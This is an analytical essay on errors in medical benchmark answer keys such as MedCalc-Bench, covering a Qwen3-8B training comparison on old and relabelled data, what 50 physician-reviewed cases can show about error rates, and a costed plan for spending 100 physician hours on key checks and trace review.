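Wrong labels also affect models trained on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B on the same 4,593 questions from MedCalc-Bench's training set, rewarding one for matching the old labels and the other for matching the new ones. Both started at 28% accuracy on the 50 questions that physicians had answered. Late in training, the copy trained on the old labels averaged 38.4%, and the copy trained on the new labels averaged 51.9%.

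The direction of this result is convincing, but its size is less certain. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points, which seems to describe how much accuracy varied between saved versions of the models. The real uncertainty is larger, because there were only 50 questions and one training run for each set of labels. The questions were also ones where the choice of label mattered most.

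The gain was 8.7 points across all 887 relabelled questions. Those answers were graded against labels from the same process that produced the second copy's training labels, which gave that copy an advantage. The gain was about 1 point on three other sets of questions, including MedQA.

### Why 50 disputed cases can't give an error rate

The physicians' answers differed from the old label in 80% of the 50 cases. The researchers chose these cases because the two labels disagreed, so at least one label had to be wrong. The labels usually agree in the rest of the test, so the 80% figure doesn't apply to the test as a whole.

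The 50 cases are probably not typical of all 286 disputed ones, because Ye and colleagues drew them from a list ranked by disagreement. An old label that differs from the new one by a factor of three is more likely to be wrong than one that differs by 6%. If the 50 cases were typical, about 229 of the old labels would be wrong, or 22% of the test. Ye and colleagues make a similar assumption in an appendix. The models' answers conflict with 27% of the old labels, but physicians have not confirmed that at least that many are wrong.

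The true figure could still be higher, because no physician looked at the other 761 questions. The old and new labels agree within 5% on only 601 of these, though the appendix treats all 761 as agreeing. The copies of the model did not agree on the other 160, which are probably among the hardest in the test.

The 601 agreed labels are likely to be more accurate, since two different processes reached the same number. But both processes depended on language models, which may use the same outdated formula or overlook the same missing fact. If 5% of these labels are wrong, the test contains another 30 errors, and if 10% are wrong, another 60. Reviewers who see only disputed cases can't find any of them. Physicians could have checked a random sample of 60 agreed labels in relatively little time. If they had found no errors, the error rate among the 601 would very likely be below 5%.

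Some hours should also go to second opinions, because more than one answer can be defensible. Many of the notes describe weeks of illness, and the question doesn't specify which day to score. Rules also change. Doctors compare opioid doses by converting them to an equivalent amount of morphine. For a patient taking 100 mg of methadone a day, the factor of 12 in older guidance from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention gives 1,200 mg. The current factor of 4.7 gives 470 mg, and some US states still publish the older figures.

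### A plan for 100 physician hours

Suppose an organiser wants to know how often a model's reasoning contains errors on 1,000 exam questions. The budget is 100 hours split among three physicians, or about $14,000 at $140 an hour.

Language models can do the first round of checking. Several models answer every question, and the organiser flags the questions where the models agree on an answer that differs from the key. This is cheap. *JHealthBench-L* spent a total of $60 on commercial models, which it used both to answer and to grade.

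| Task | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Three physicians label the same 5 traces and discuss them | 10 |
| Key checks | 80 flagged questions, three physicians each | 17 |
| Trace review | 78 randomly chosen traces, one physician each | 38 |
| Second readings | 39 of those traces again, plus a third physician for disagreements | 24 |
| Random check | 120 unflagged questions, one physician each, and two more after an objection | 11 |

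**Answer-key checks** come right after calibration, so that the physicians know which keys are faulty before they read the traces. Each flagged question needs three physicians because a lone physician objects to many keys that colleagues would accept. Checking only the flagged questions this way takes 17 hours, while checking all 1,000 would take 212, more than twice the budget.

**Trace review** gets the largest share of hours because the organiser needs it to answer their question. By the earlier sample-size calculation, reviewing 78 traces of seven steps gives a margin of about 5 percentage points and takes 38 hours, at 29 minutes per trace. Halving the margin would take four times as many traces and about 150 hours. If the physicians record their own answers before reviewing the traces, those answers also provide an extra opinion on 78 answer keys without taking more physician time. If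 a judge model labels the remaining traces, the organiser can also use the physicians' labels to correct the error rate estimated from the judge's labels.

**Second readings** take 19 hours, plus 5 to settle disagreements. The two clinicians who marked sentences about surgery for Recchia and colleagues disagreed on a fifth of them. At that rate, 39 traces would produce about 55 disputed steps, which allows five or six minutes for each. The organiser could instead use the 19 hours to review 39 new traces, but would only narrow the margin from 5 points to about 4. A single reviewer who misses half of the errors can distort the rate by more than that, and the organiser would have little sign of it without second readings.

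**The random check** is the only part designed to show what the automated flags miss, though it is also the easiest to cut because most of the questions will turn out to be fine. One physician checks each of 120 questions, which takes 8.5 hours. If that physician objects to about 15% of the keys, as physicians did on MedQA, two colleagues then both check those 18 questions, which takes another 2.5 hours in total. This takes less time than having three physicians check every question, but it misses any fault the first physician accepts.

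Suppose the check finds 6 faulty questions in a sample of 120 unflagged ones. The best estimate for all 920 unflagged questions is 46 faulty ones, with a plausible range from about 20 to 100. That could easily be more than the number of faulty questions among the 80 flagged. If the check finds none, there could still be about 23 faulty questions among the 920.

How to divide physician hours depends on the purpose of the review. A developer who wants examples of errors to fix should move perhaps half of the trace review to steps that a judge model has flagged, because physicians will find more errors per hour there. The organiser must then weight the results or leave the flagged steps out when calculating the error rate.

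The times in this plan come from other projects, so the organiser should replace them with times measured in the calibration session. A key check in which physicians look things up could easily take twice as long as the one for MedQA. The 29 minutes per trace may be too high, because it comes from unusually hard questions. If traces take 40 minutes instead, the same 38 hours will cover about 57 of them, with a margin of nearly 6 points. Reviewing fewer traces is a smaller loss than dropping the second readings or the random check to fit in all 78.
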